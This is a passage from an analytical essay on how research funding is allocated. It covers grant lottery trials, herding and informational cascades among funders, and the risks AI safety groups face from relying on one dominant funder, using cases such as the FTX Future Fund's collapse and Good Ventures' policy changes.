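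The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because its grants last up to two years and it needs more time to see what the research produced. If 60% of the first 1,702 applications passed the check, about 1,000 entered the draw in the first year, which is more than the power calculation requires. But £10,000 probably changes a career less than a large grant does, so the effect may be too small to detect even with several thousand people.

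### A jury and a lottery side by side

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany set up the most direct test of judgement in its "Experiment!" programme, which paid for risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. According to DORA (2025), a campaign to improve the way institutions assess research, the foundation's programme directors first checked which applications were eligible and fitted the scheme. An outside jury then chose the best 15 to 20. Finally, the foundation entered all the eligible applications in a lottery, including the jury's choices, and drew the same number at random.

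Because the jury's choices stayed in the lottery drum, the drawn projects are a random sample of everything eligible, and comparing the two groups shows how much better the jury did than chance. If the foundation had removed the jury's choices first, it would have been comparing them with the projects the jury had passed over.

The Volkswagen Foundation planned to repeat the draw in three further calls and to compare the finished projects in both groups. Four calls would give 60 to 80 projects per group. If the results vary as much as they did in New Zealand, that is enough to detect a difference of about 50%, which would mean the jury was very good at picking projects. A modest advantage like the one seen at NIH would be too small to detect.

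Early reports dealt more with how the procedure worked. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reports that grant winners told the evaluators the lottery helped small subjects, because juries tend to consist of people from large disciplines. *Everyone Is Equal in the Lottery Drum* (2025), an article on the accompanying research, also emphasises the programme's value for testing review procedures. Mutz and Daniel (2023) used "Experiment!" to work out how funders should evaluate lotteries, and recommended a doubly randomised preference trial. In such a trial, some applicants choose between a jury and a lottery, while others are assigned to one at random. This lets researchers separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of getting one's preferred procedure.

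### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

Most grant lotteries spare reviewers from ranking applications, but applicants still write full proposals, most of which are rejected. The Freiraum programme of Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds new approaches to university teaching, held its lottery before applicants wrote full proposals. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 summaries of up to 1,500 characters. It drew 500 at random from the 5,792 eligible summaries, received 461 full proposals and funded 152 of them after peer review.

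Luebber and colleagues compared 2023 and 2024, when the foundation held a lottery, with 2022, when it accepted only the first 600 proposals for review. Women's share of applicants rose from 40.8% to about 45%, and their share of grants rose from 38.0% to about 47%, which the paper's summary reports as increases of roughly 10% and 23%. But the number of women with grants fell from about 89 to 72 between 2022 and 2024 because the foundation funded fewer projects. The evidence for the change in women's share of grants is also weak, because the 90% confidence interval for the rise in 2024 runs from 0.8 to 17.8 percentage points and other things may have changed between the years.

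Applicants said that they and their collaborators spent about 72 hours on a full proposal and 11 on a summary. From such answers, Luebber and colleagues estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have cost if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. However, the €13.13 million figure comes from a simulation, and only about 16% of applicants answered the survey.

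The foundation had €50 million to give away. Including everyone's time, the total cost was about €54 million with the lottery and would have been about €63 million if reviewers had judged every application. Full review would have had to produce projects roughly 17% better to break even. Choosing 152 projects from all 5,792 applications instead of from 461 raises i from 1.1 to 2.3. With NIH's r of 0.09 and a σ of twice the average, the chosen projects would be about 18% better. So the two methods are about equally worthwhile if the reviewers are as good as NIH's. If they are better, full review is the better choice because the lottery discards too many good projects.

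Luebber and colleagues could not read the proposals, so nobody checked their quality directly, but reviewers said it was about what they had expected. Applicants split almost evenly, with 49.6% preferring the lottery and 47.8% conventional review. Most liked the lighter workload, but only a quarter expected the lottery to fund better projects.

This case for lotteries is weaker for small AI safety grants. A lottery would save applicants almost no time when the form is as short as the one for BlueDot's Rapid Grants.

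### A simulation of one central funder

Experiments with real grants take years, so *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, by the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, simulates five decades of research. In the simulation, every possible project is a square on a map, with similar projects next to each other, and the square's height represents the project's value. Scientists start in random places, work on a project for two to seven years, then try to move to the highest neighbouring square. Each year, those who have finished compete with newcomers for money from a single funder.

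Avin gave the funder different rules for choosing:

- **Peer review:** fund the highest squares within two steps of past or present projects, since reviewers can't judge anything more unfamiliar.
- **Lottery:** fund applicants at random.
- **Old boys:** keep funding the original scientists and admit nobody new.
- **Triage:** spend half the money by peer review, and the other half by lottery on projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge.
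- **Perfect knowledge:** fund the highest squares anywhere, which no real funder can do.

Finishing a project reduces the value of its square on the map to zero, because a discovery only counts once. In the fuller version, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and raises the value of a group of projects elsewhere on the map.

On large maps, the lottery found much more of value than peer review, because reviewers kept choosing projects in familiar areas. In the fuller version of Avin's model, the lottery did about as well as funding with perfect knowledge. Peer review improved when Avin let reviewers judge projects further from past work, but triage still beat it even when reviewers could see four or five steps away instead of two. Avin chose two steps based on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, which found that reviewers' scores for a proposal fell sharply once more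 than 70% of its key terms were new.

Some of the model's assumptions favour lotteries. All its scientists are equally able, so a funder gains nothing from recognising talent. No project does harm, and all cost about the same. Avin also didn't test a funder who deliberately seeks out unfamiliar projects and picks the most promising, which is closer to what Coefficient says it wants from Project Tailwind. Avin warned against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* adds that, in such models, a lottery explores more but gives up the efficiency that comes from using past results.

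The model has only one patron, which does well by awarding half its budget by lottery, though people sometimes use such results to argue for many patrons. The benefit in the simulation comes from funding unfamiliar work, which a large foundation can do as well as a small one if it wants to. Extra patrons would help if they could judge research areas that the large funder's reviewers cannot see.

### How far this carries over to AI safety

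Each of these trials changed how one funder chose projects from a single budget, so none varied the number of funders. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a later trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals while a panel reviewed the same ones. The foundation promised to fund the choices of both groups. This trial is closer to the question because it changed who judged the proposals, but it still had only one funder.

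The trials also concern choosing among applications, but much AI safety money isn't given out that way. Manifund reports that Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research, Macroscopic does the same and doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. If Coefficient's staff are good at noticing what the field lacks and persuading someone to build it, a lottery among applicants wouldn't measure that skill.

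The value of r for NIH's panels also can't be assumed to hold for an AI safety funder. NIH's reviewers are working scientists who assess established laboratories with long publication records. AI safety grantmakers often assess young people with almost no record, in a field where a good plan can be out of date within a year, which should make prediction harder. But full-time grantmakers can talk to applicants, call their colleagues and watch how earlier grants went. NIH's figure also comes from applications that were already in the top fifth, where differences are hardest to see.

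A funder that doubts its own forecasts can release money in stages instead of guessing or drawing lots. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) stresses the value of this approach. A funder that pays for six months of work and then looks at the results needs less foresight than one that commits $5 million at the start. Project Tailwind works this way, and Timaeus was funded in a similar but less formal way, first by regrantors and then by larger funders. Staged funding favors funders that can afford the later stages or can count on someone else to pay for them.

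### A trial that AI safety funders could run

A lottery trial might look like the round that grantmaking.ai held in the summer of 2026, except that three reviewers chose the winners on merit. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The round left 58 endorsed projects unfunded, which suggests that there were enough candidates for a lottery, although one person involved had commented during the round that the field seemed to have plenty of money and too few great applicants.

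In a similar round, the reviewers could record their scores separately, screen out weak or dangerous projects, and fund their favourite 17 outright. The platform would then draw 16 winners at random from the other 74. Two years later, experienced researchers would rate what all 91 people had done, without knowing which group each project belonged to. Winners of Brooks's round had to promise brief public updates every quarter, and a small payment might persuade unfunded applicants to report too.

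Comparing the 16 projects that won the lottery with the 58 that lost would show what the money achieved, and comparing the 17 favourites with the 16 winners would show what the reviewers' judgement added. One round is far too small for either comparison. If outcomes vary as much as New Zealand's did, it would take about ten rounds to detect a 20% difference in the first comparison, and the same ten rounds could reveal a difference of about 30% in the second. The platform has said it hopes to give away around $1 million a month if the first round goes well, so ten rounds would take less than a year and cost about $10 million, roughly half a per cent of what the field's funders expect to give in 2026. Almost all of that money would go to projects that reviewers had endorsed.

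BlueDot, which makes far more grants, could recruit people faster by drawing lots among borderline applicants. For larger grants, the best pool may be applicants to the Alignment Project, the alignment research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI reports that it received over 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 grantees. Choosing some winners by lot from the shortlist would take little extra work, but reaching 720 people would take about seven rounds of that size.

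A variation would bear more directly on whether to have few or many funders. The platform could randomly split the applications in half. For one half, the three reviewers would share a budget and decide by majority vote. For the other, each reviewer would control a third of the budget and could fund a project alone. If separate budgets produced more outstanding projects, that would support the claim that committees reject good ideas. It would not show that the money should come from separate patrons, because one patron could pay for both halves.

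## Whether more funders means more independent judgement

Separate patrons must think for themselves to find good projects that a committee would miss. They may copy one another, which is called herding. Even without copying, they may make the same mistakes because they know the same people and have read the same things.

### How careful funders end up copying each other

Herding doesn't require laziness or a wish to fit in, as *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed with a simple model. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and several funders consider it in turn. Each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. Each can see whether earlier funders said yes or no, but not why.

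1. The first funder acts on their own verdict.
2. The second funder can work out what the first one thought. If their verdicts agree, the second makes the same choice. If they conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies it whatever their own verdict, because the two earlier choices together outweigh it. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have copied anyway, and so copies too. Everyone after that does the same, which is called an informational cascade.
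4. If the first two made different choices, these cancel out and the third funder is in the same position as the first.

When the project is good, the chance that the first two funders both say yes is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.48. The chance that both say no is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.28. If they disagree, the process starts again with the same odds. The group therefore settles on the right answer 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%, of the time and on the wrong one about 37%.

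One funder working alone would be wrong 40% of the time, and a long line of funders who watch each other does barely better. Eleven funders who judged separately and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 25% of the time. In this example, a cascade has begun after two funders in 76% of cases and after ten in more than 99.9%.

Many projects need only one funder to say yes, much as a paper can be sent to one journal after another until one accepts it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the journal example to show that if referees learn of earlier rejections, each rejection makes the next more likely, and a good paper may never appear. With the numbers above, eleven funders approached in turn all refuse a good project 28% of the time if each knows about the earlier refusals, and almost never if none does. But knowing about refusals also keeps out some bad projects, which find a funder 52%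 of the time when funders know about earlier refusals and 99.6% of the time when they don't.

### What would stop a cascade

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, explains that the problem arises when people see what others chose but not what they knew. If each funder could also read the earlier funders' private verdicts, the evidence would accumulate and later funders would almost certainly get the answer right. Published notes on why a grantmaker said yes or no would therefore reveal much more than a public list of grants, which shows only choices.

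Funders can also learn from the size of each other's grants. Cascades are less likely when people can choose any amount instead of yes or no, because small differences in opinion then lead to small differences in what they do. A $10,000 grant and a $500,000 grant to the same group give other funders different information, although both would count as a yes in the model.

Funders who trust their own judgement help the others too. If a funder whose verdict conflicted with the previous choice always followed their own verdict instead of tossing a coin, the group's error rate would fall from 37% to 31%. The order of decisions also matters. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not follow their elders.

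The survey uses "fashion leaders" to mean people whom others believe to be better informed. Suppose that Coefficient Giving decides first and is right 62% of the time, while everyone else is right 60% of the time. Each of the others does best by copying it, so the field is wrong 38% of the time, slightly more often than if nobody had an advantage. If Coefficient were right 75% of the time, copying it would work as well as a vote among eleven independent funders. Whether deferring to the largest funder is wise depends on how much better its judgement is, which nobody has measured.

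Cascades are also fragile. They are based on little more information than one person has, so a single new piece of public evidence can reverse them. Grantees funded because of a cascade could therefore lose several funders at once.

### Funders who make the same mistakes

Funders who never look at each other's choices may still think alike. If the errors of n funders each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two funders' errors is r, the variance of their average judgement is

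σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as funders join, so the average of their judgements can never be more reliable than that of 1/r independent judges. The table shows how many independent judges would be as reliable as a group of funders.

| Funders | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

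If the correlation between funders' errors (r) is 0.5, going from 11 funders to 100 adds almost no independent judgement. Adding a fourth like-minded funder to a group of three raises the group's value from the equivalent of 1.5 independent judges to 1.6. Adding an equally good funder whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to 2.3. This funder would be the better addition even if their errors were typically almost twice as large as the others'.

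The r in the formula is the correlation between funders' errors, not how often they agree. Two excellent judges will agree most of the time because both are right. Measuring r requires knowing how the projects turned out, and AI safety has no accepted way to score that.

### Do real funders herd?

Foundations do fund the same grantees. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) reports that two funders who share one recipient are 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. The paper attributes the overlap to common priorities, and one of its examples makes that plausible. Two Nebraska foundations both gave to the University of Nebraska and to Creighton University, as local foundations probably would even if they never spoke to each other. The figure is therefore evidence that funders cluster, but it can't show whether they copy one another's choices.

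Online lending offers a better test because we know the order of contributions and, eventually, whether each loan is repaid. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (2023) measures herding by how closely each lender's contribution matches the previous one, then checks whether the borrowers delivered and repaid. Herding helped when lenders followed people with a strong record of successful investments, and even novices could then pick out the best borrowers. But when lenders reflexively copied inexperienced ones, money was more likely to go to borrowers who defaulted instead of to more deserving ones.

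An AI safety donor who wants to follow experienced funders has a harder task than these lenders, because the donor has no repayment record to show whose judgement is good. A funder's reputation may reflect its size or age more than its results.

The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues lists other cases in which people do worse by following earlier choices. Patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them. In an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade, professional investors followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

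In the most telling experiment, researchers set up several separate copies of the same music market and let visitors see which songs earlier visitors to their copy had downloaded. A song's popularity in one copy was a poor predictor of its popularity in another. If quality had determined popularity, the rankings would have been much the same everywhere, so early choices must have mattered a great deal. Nobody can rerun the history of a research field, but a funding platform could show one group of donors the commitments made so far, hide them from another group, and compare the two sets of grants.

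### Early winners and later money

A grant may make the next funder more willing to pay, even when the applicant won the first one by luck. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt tested this in 2018 with early-career applicants to the main Dutch research funder. They compared applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with almost equally promising ones who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, those just below the threshold won half as much grant money as those just above it, according to Williams's news report on the research, *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*.

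The gap arose partly because the unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply for other funding, so a cascade of reviewers following earlier decisions can't explain all of it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that the winners had more resources to spend on further applications.

British evidence supports the same conclusion. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career medical grants went on to raise more research income than unsuccessful applicants. Their other academic results were no different overall, although women who won were cited more and had more influence in their field than women who didn't. If grant winners go on to raise more money but mostly don't do better research, later funders are probably giving too much weight to the earlier decision.

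In AI safety, too, it may be hard to tell whether funders judge independently. Timaeus got its first money from Manifund's regrantors and more from SFF within the same half-year. The regrantors may have spotted a good project and SFF's evaluators independently agreed, or the first grant may have helped persuade the evaluators. The record of who gave what would be the same in both cases.

### Studies of how many funders a researcher has

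Several studies count the funders behind each paper or researcher, and most find better results with more funders. Gök, Rigby and Shapira (2016) found that papers with a greater variety of funders tended to be cited more, while those with more intensive funding tended to be cited less. Wang, Wei and Ye (2025) found that papers with several funders did better than papers with one, although funded papers did not always do better than unfunded ones.

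Neither result shows that variety improves research. A paper by ten people at five universities is likely to list more funders than a paper by one person, and may be cited more because more people worked on it or know about it. In a 2018 study of seven fields, Yan and colleagues found that funded papers were cited more than unfunded ones. The difference was greater for papers with several authors or institutions, though less so in medicine. Strong projects may also attract more funders.

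Fortin and Currie compared individual researchers instead of papers. Some of the Canadian scientists they studied also had grants from the country's health research council. These were usually much larger than their grants from the natural sciences council. Those researchers had no greater impact than colleagues with the same natural sciences funding and no health grant. Researchers who also had money from Québec's own science fund or from a national fund for equipment did no better. Fortin and Currie concluded that researchers should not be allowed to hold grants from more than one council.

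This result implies that if two councils separately choose the same person, the field has paid for two judgements but funded only one researcher. A second funder adds more when it picks people the first one missed.

These studies all ask how many funders a recipient has, and none compares a field with three funders to a field with thirty.

### The backgrounds of AI safety's grantmakers

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, looked at how similar the field's grantmakers were. He went through the public profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. None of them appeared to have worked as a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The closest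 were a former fundraiser, three people with a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two who had briefly held unrelated jobs at mainstream charities.

Green-Lowe also counted political experience, treating each person with several years of advocacy as one expert, each borderline case as half and each person with only incidental experience as 15%:

- **Advocacy:** 1 clear expert, 5 borderline cases and 10 people with incidental experience, or the equivalent of 5 experts
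- **Research:** 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds, plus partial credit for others, or the equivalent of 19 researchers

The ratio is almost four to one. Green-Lowe had earlier estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and argued that grantmakers fund research because research is what they know.

Green-Lowe, who made the count, had a grievance because all five funders had turned down a request from the Center for AI Policy. The count also has gaps, since SFF doesn't name all its evaluators and public profiles are incomplete. The weights of 50% and 15% are guesses, though changing them a little would not reverse the result. Green-Lowe also noted that Open Philanthropy had hired a government expert that April and that Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist.

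The more important weakness is that people with similar careers don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Grantmakers who have worked in AI safety may agree because they understand it. Someone who has spent ten years awarding grants to homeless shelters knows how to run a fair competition, but not whether a new way of testing language models will work. This argument is less convincing for lobbying, because few of the grantmakers had any direct experience of it. The funders do consult outsiders, but Green-Lowe doubted that some of them were senior enough or that grantmakers had much reason to follow their advice. One SFF evaluator told the Center for AI Policy that they had been "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

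Open Philanthropy had seen the danger itself. In 2016 it conceded that its approach risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people".

Five refusals are weaker evidence against a project if the funders did not judge it independently. If they did, and each was right 60% of the time, a project that began with even odds of being good would now have only a 12% chance. If the last three followed the first two, the chance would be about 37%. If all five thought exactly alike, it would be 40%. The reasons given to the Center for AI Policy differed. Open Philanthropy doubted its lobbying record, Longview said that its donors had better options, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that its public messages blurred different risks. That counts a little against simple copying, but funders can find a reason to give for a decision they made on other grounds.

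Green-Lowe mainly proposed that the existing funders hire at least ten new people with political experience and at least ten from mainstream foundations. This would lower r without adding patrons. Green-Lowe also suggested that medium-sized donors pay for their own investigation, at about $50,000 for a three-month contract. A donor with $100,000 would have half the money left, so the investigation would have to find grants twice as good as those the donor would otherwise have made to break even. With $1 million to give, grants about 5% better would be enough.

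### Deferring to the largest funder

Smaller funders can keep deferring to a large funder even when it asks them to defer less. In August 2023, EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, announced that it was separating from Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had paid for all of EA Funds' operations and for much of the budgets of two of its funds. The chairs of those two funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, where their supervisor sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

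Some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either calebp, who ran EA Funds, or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. This is good evidence of deference because it comes from an insider and the large funder itself argued against it. Still, most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from other sources, and Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its grants.

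Both sides wanted people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which hoped that other grantmakers would guard against its blind spots. The chairs agreed to step down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match of $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. Other donors would now decide how much of the match each fund received, but Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of the money raised through it.

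Independence was also expensive. Even with the match, calebp expected the Long-Term Future Fund to fall about $640,000 a month short of what it could usefully spend. The fund filled its match by December 2023 but has since closed, so the attempt to create an independent judge did not last.

Other accounts of deference are anecdotes. One person who has worked for charities inside and outside effective altruism wrote in a post that an organisation had changed its strategy after about three sentences of feedback from a funder. On two occasions, leaders told the writer that they had adopted a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it. The writer named nobody, described the post as extremely low-confidence, and guessed that distorted information was a bigger problem in animal welfare and global health than in work on catastrophic risks.

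In the discussion that followed, one commenter distinguished deferring to a funder's views in action from adopting them as beliefs. A group that depends on Open Philanthropy has to act on its views to some extent, whether or not it shares them. If the group also adopts those views, they count twice, through the money and through the people who appear to agree. A donor who hears the same opinion from several grantees may therefore be hearing only their funder's opinion.

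Large funders are also likely to miss bad news. Groups have good reason not to tell their main patron about their failures, and they seldom criticise competitors for fear of looking spiteful. A funder that everyone defers to may therefore know more about the field's plans than about its problems. A smaller patron might hear more about those problems if applicants have less to lose by being frank.

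### Funders who adjust to each other's grants

Separate judgements matter less if one funder cancels out another's decision. In early 2023, a group that was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy received $200,000 from SFF's Speculators. Open Philanthropy then approved the smaller of the group's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. The person who spread this story at first also claimed that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant it had already promised, but later withdrew that claim.

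The subtraction still had an effect. If a large funder always tops a project up to the amount it thinks right, a small funder's grant leaves the project with the same total and gives the large funder more to spend elsewhere. The small funder's opinion changes the project's total only when the small funder wants to give more than that amount. An Open Philanthropy staff member couldn't identify the case but agreed that it was bad practice to fully offset another funder's money after agreeing to a grant.

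Funders have sensible reasons to subtract some of what others give. A group may do well on $100,000 and badly on $200,000 if it grows too fast, and a researcher who needs one year's salary doesn't need two. Habryka described a compromise from earlier grant rounds that lets both funders' opinions affect the result. If one funder would give a project $100,000 and another would give it $300,000, each pays half of its own figure and the project gets $200,000.

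A funder can also react to another funder's grants by avoiding the same organisations. One individual donor wrote that, as a rule of thumb, they did not want to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because they were 80% sure that it had bad judgement on AI policy. A critic answered that doing the opposite of someone you distrust isn't a way of finding the truth. A donor who always did the opposite of Open Philanthropy would depend on its choices as much as one who always copied them. This donor said that in the end they had looked at what each organisation did, which made the rule unnecessary.

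### Agreement that comes from knowing more

Some overlap between funders is harmless. They may agree because they have seen the same strong evidence, and a second funder who trusts a well-informed first one saves the applicant a round of interviews. The online lenders did best when they followed people with good records. Co-funding also gives both patrons a reason to compare their assessments. In the cascade model, this helps if they share their reasons as well as their decisions.

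There is some evidence that AI safety funders have not all considered the same projects. Asya Bergal, while working for both the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. That estimate is old and covers mostly small applicants. The overlap is much larger among established organisations, judging by Muehlhauser's statement that many of SFF's recent grantees were groups that Coefficient was happy to fund generously. SFF's patrons have also disagreed about the same applicant, as they did about The Future Society in 2023.

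Coefficient's funding decisions alone are weak evidence of what it thinks of a group. Muehlhauser explains that good groups can still run short of money because Coefficient wants them to have other donors, or thinks another dollar would do slightly less good there than elsewhere. Coefficient may also have funded the group recently, or not have had time to reassess it. A small donor who takes the gap as a sign that Coefficient found something wrong would be starting a cascade based on a misunderstanding. One commenter asked Coefficient to tell SFF which of these reasons applied to which applicants.

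The easiest safeguard would be for funders to record their ratings before they learn what others have decided, and to share their reasons afterwards. If SFF keeps its evaluators' ratings from before and after their debates, it could check how far their opinions converge and whether the best-known evaluators influence the others most.

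## What happens to researchers when a dominant funder says no

A refusal does little harm if another funder can replace the money, which depends on who is refusing. If Coefficient Giving had stopped funding AI safety in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total the same. On the figures they expect for 2026, they would have to give 2.2 times as much. The largest groups would have the most trouble finding a replacement, because few other funders could afford a grant like Resolution's, whereas dozens of people could replace a regrantor who drops a $15,000 project. The difficulty of replacing the largest funder is the basis of Lewars's complaint about a market with one buyer.

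Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many organisations in the field got roughly 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures stopped funding one of them, its other donors would have to give five times as much to keep it the same size.

If funders decide independently, a group with several of them will lose funding more often than a group with one, but will nearly always survive the loss. If each funder has a 10% chance of dropping a group in a given year, a group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing its whole budget. A group that gets a quarter of its budget from each of four funders has a 34% chance of losing at least one of them, but only a 5% chance of losing half its budget or more, and about a one in 10,000 chance of losing it all.

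### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety lost one of its largest funders in a single day in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund had started that February with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its stated main aim for 2022 was to test new ways of giving, chiefly regranting and an open call for applications. Howcroft (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, that by June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments across all its causes. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of the grants it had promised.

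Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 grant from FTX's fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left on 1 February after asking to put his place on hold. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

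People who had already been paid risked losing the money, because a bankrupt company's estate may be able to recover payments the company made shortly before it failed. One recipient of more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were trying to give it back. The estate pursued the largest gifts first and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, though some people with grants under $50,000 also received demand letters. The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, so for two years many grantees could not be sure they would keep the money.

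Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, funded some of them. It invited applications from people working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community who had lost promised grants or wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It lists $753,162 in grants to help individuals change course, which would have covered fewer than five people with grants the size of Kettnaker's. It also made grants to organisations, which it recorded separately.

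The surviving funder also had less to give. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. In November it paused most new commitments in the areas it called longtermist, meaning AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It ended the pause around the turn of the year and set a higher standard for grants.

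To set that standard, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and worked out how far down the list their budget would reach. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) estimated that about 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted would have met the new standard outright and another 30% would have met it under some conditions, with a best guess of 55% overall. A group that had never received FTX money could therefore lose its funding because FTX failed. Karnofsky still expected total spending in these areas to hold steady or rise, but many more good projects were now competing for it.

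Karnofsky could say little in public about where the new line lay, because staff had defined it by comparison with particular past grants. In the comments, someone from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole ranking so that founders could design projects closer to its goals. The commenter added that the uncertainty made Charity Entrepreneurship more hesitant to start groups that would rely on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams than groups that would rely on GiveWell, whose standards are public.

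This is some of the better evidence that grantees shape their plans around a dominant funder, because the person wanted to do so and saw nothing wrong with it. Publishing the ranking would have spared founders some guesswork, but also made it easier for everyone to propose the same kind of project.

### Good Ventures changes its mind, twice

In mid-2024 Good Ventures, though still solvent, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not expand into new ones. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes.

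Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping, so outsiders compiled one. It included research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Todd later added many Republican-leaning think tanks, groups connected with the LessWrong forum, and many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under the influence of an American funder. Cutting five per cent of one patron's giving can remove most of the money in a small subfield.

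In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz, the largest patron, explained his decision mostly in terms of energy rather than money. He wrote that every cause he funds takes some of his energy, and that defending one he isn't convinced by takes more. On insect welfare, for example, he would rather see someone who feels strongly about it "take the wheel". This is a good argument for having more patrons, because hiring more grantmakers doesn't help if the limit is the patron's own willingness to stand behind the grants.

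In Habryka's darker account of the episode, Open Philanthropy stopped funding certain topics and also organisations it associated with them, however good their other work was. If that is right, a group risks its whole budget by taking on one unpopular project. Habryka had a stake in this, because Open Philanthropy had earlier cut its support for everything Lightcone Infrastructure did apart from LessWrong. Habryka had then largely stopped work on Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to bring in donors besides Tallinn.

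Lightspeed was partly an attempt to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it stalled in part because it lacked Open Philanthropy's money. One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for Lightspeed, since it would distribute his money. Moskovitz wrote that they had lost valuable time on diversifying funding, and he accepted much of the responsibility. He has since put money into Habryka's next attempt, Lightcone Commons.

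Good Ventures partly reversed the policy on 1 October 2025, long after a group with six months of savings would have closed. It was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case.

### When many funders say no

The Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that Green-Lowe ran, had no dominant patron. In 2024 several donors gave it six-figure sums after half an hour on a video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise that person's salary for a year. The centre reached its full size of ten people in January 2025, and its income then fell by more than half.

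In an appeal for donations in May 2025, Green-Lowe named eight funders who had turned the centre down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Manifund and the head of AISTOF. The centre needed $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 in the bank, enough to last until the end of that month. Another possible funder would not announce its decision until June, and any grant from SFF would probably not arrive before September. The centre closed later that year.

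In this case the field had many separate funders, but they did not save the centre, possibly because they relied on each other's judgement. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the centre was not a good place for their money, which is consistent with a cascade of refusals. Their doubts may also have been justified. A former employee who wrote about the closure blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but came to give the centre's own mistakes more weight. The centre had hired too fast, and two of its founding team had left early.

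American tax law also reduced the number of funders who could step in. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can do little to support lobbying, and people who give to a lobbying nonprofit can't deduct the gift. A lobbying group may therefore depend on a few funders even in a field with many.

Small funders also shrink or disappear, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint body, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund last announced grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund. The Navigation Fund, a foundation built on a cryptocurrency fortune, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

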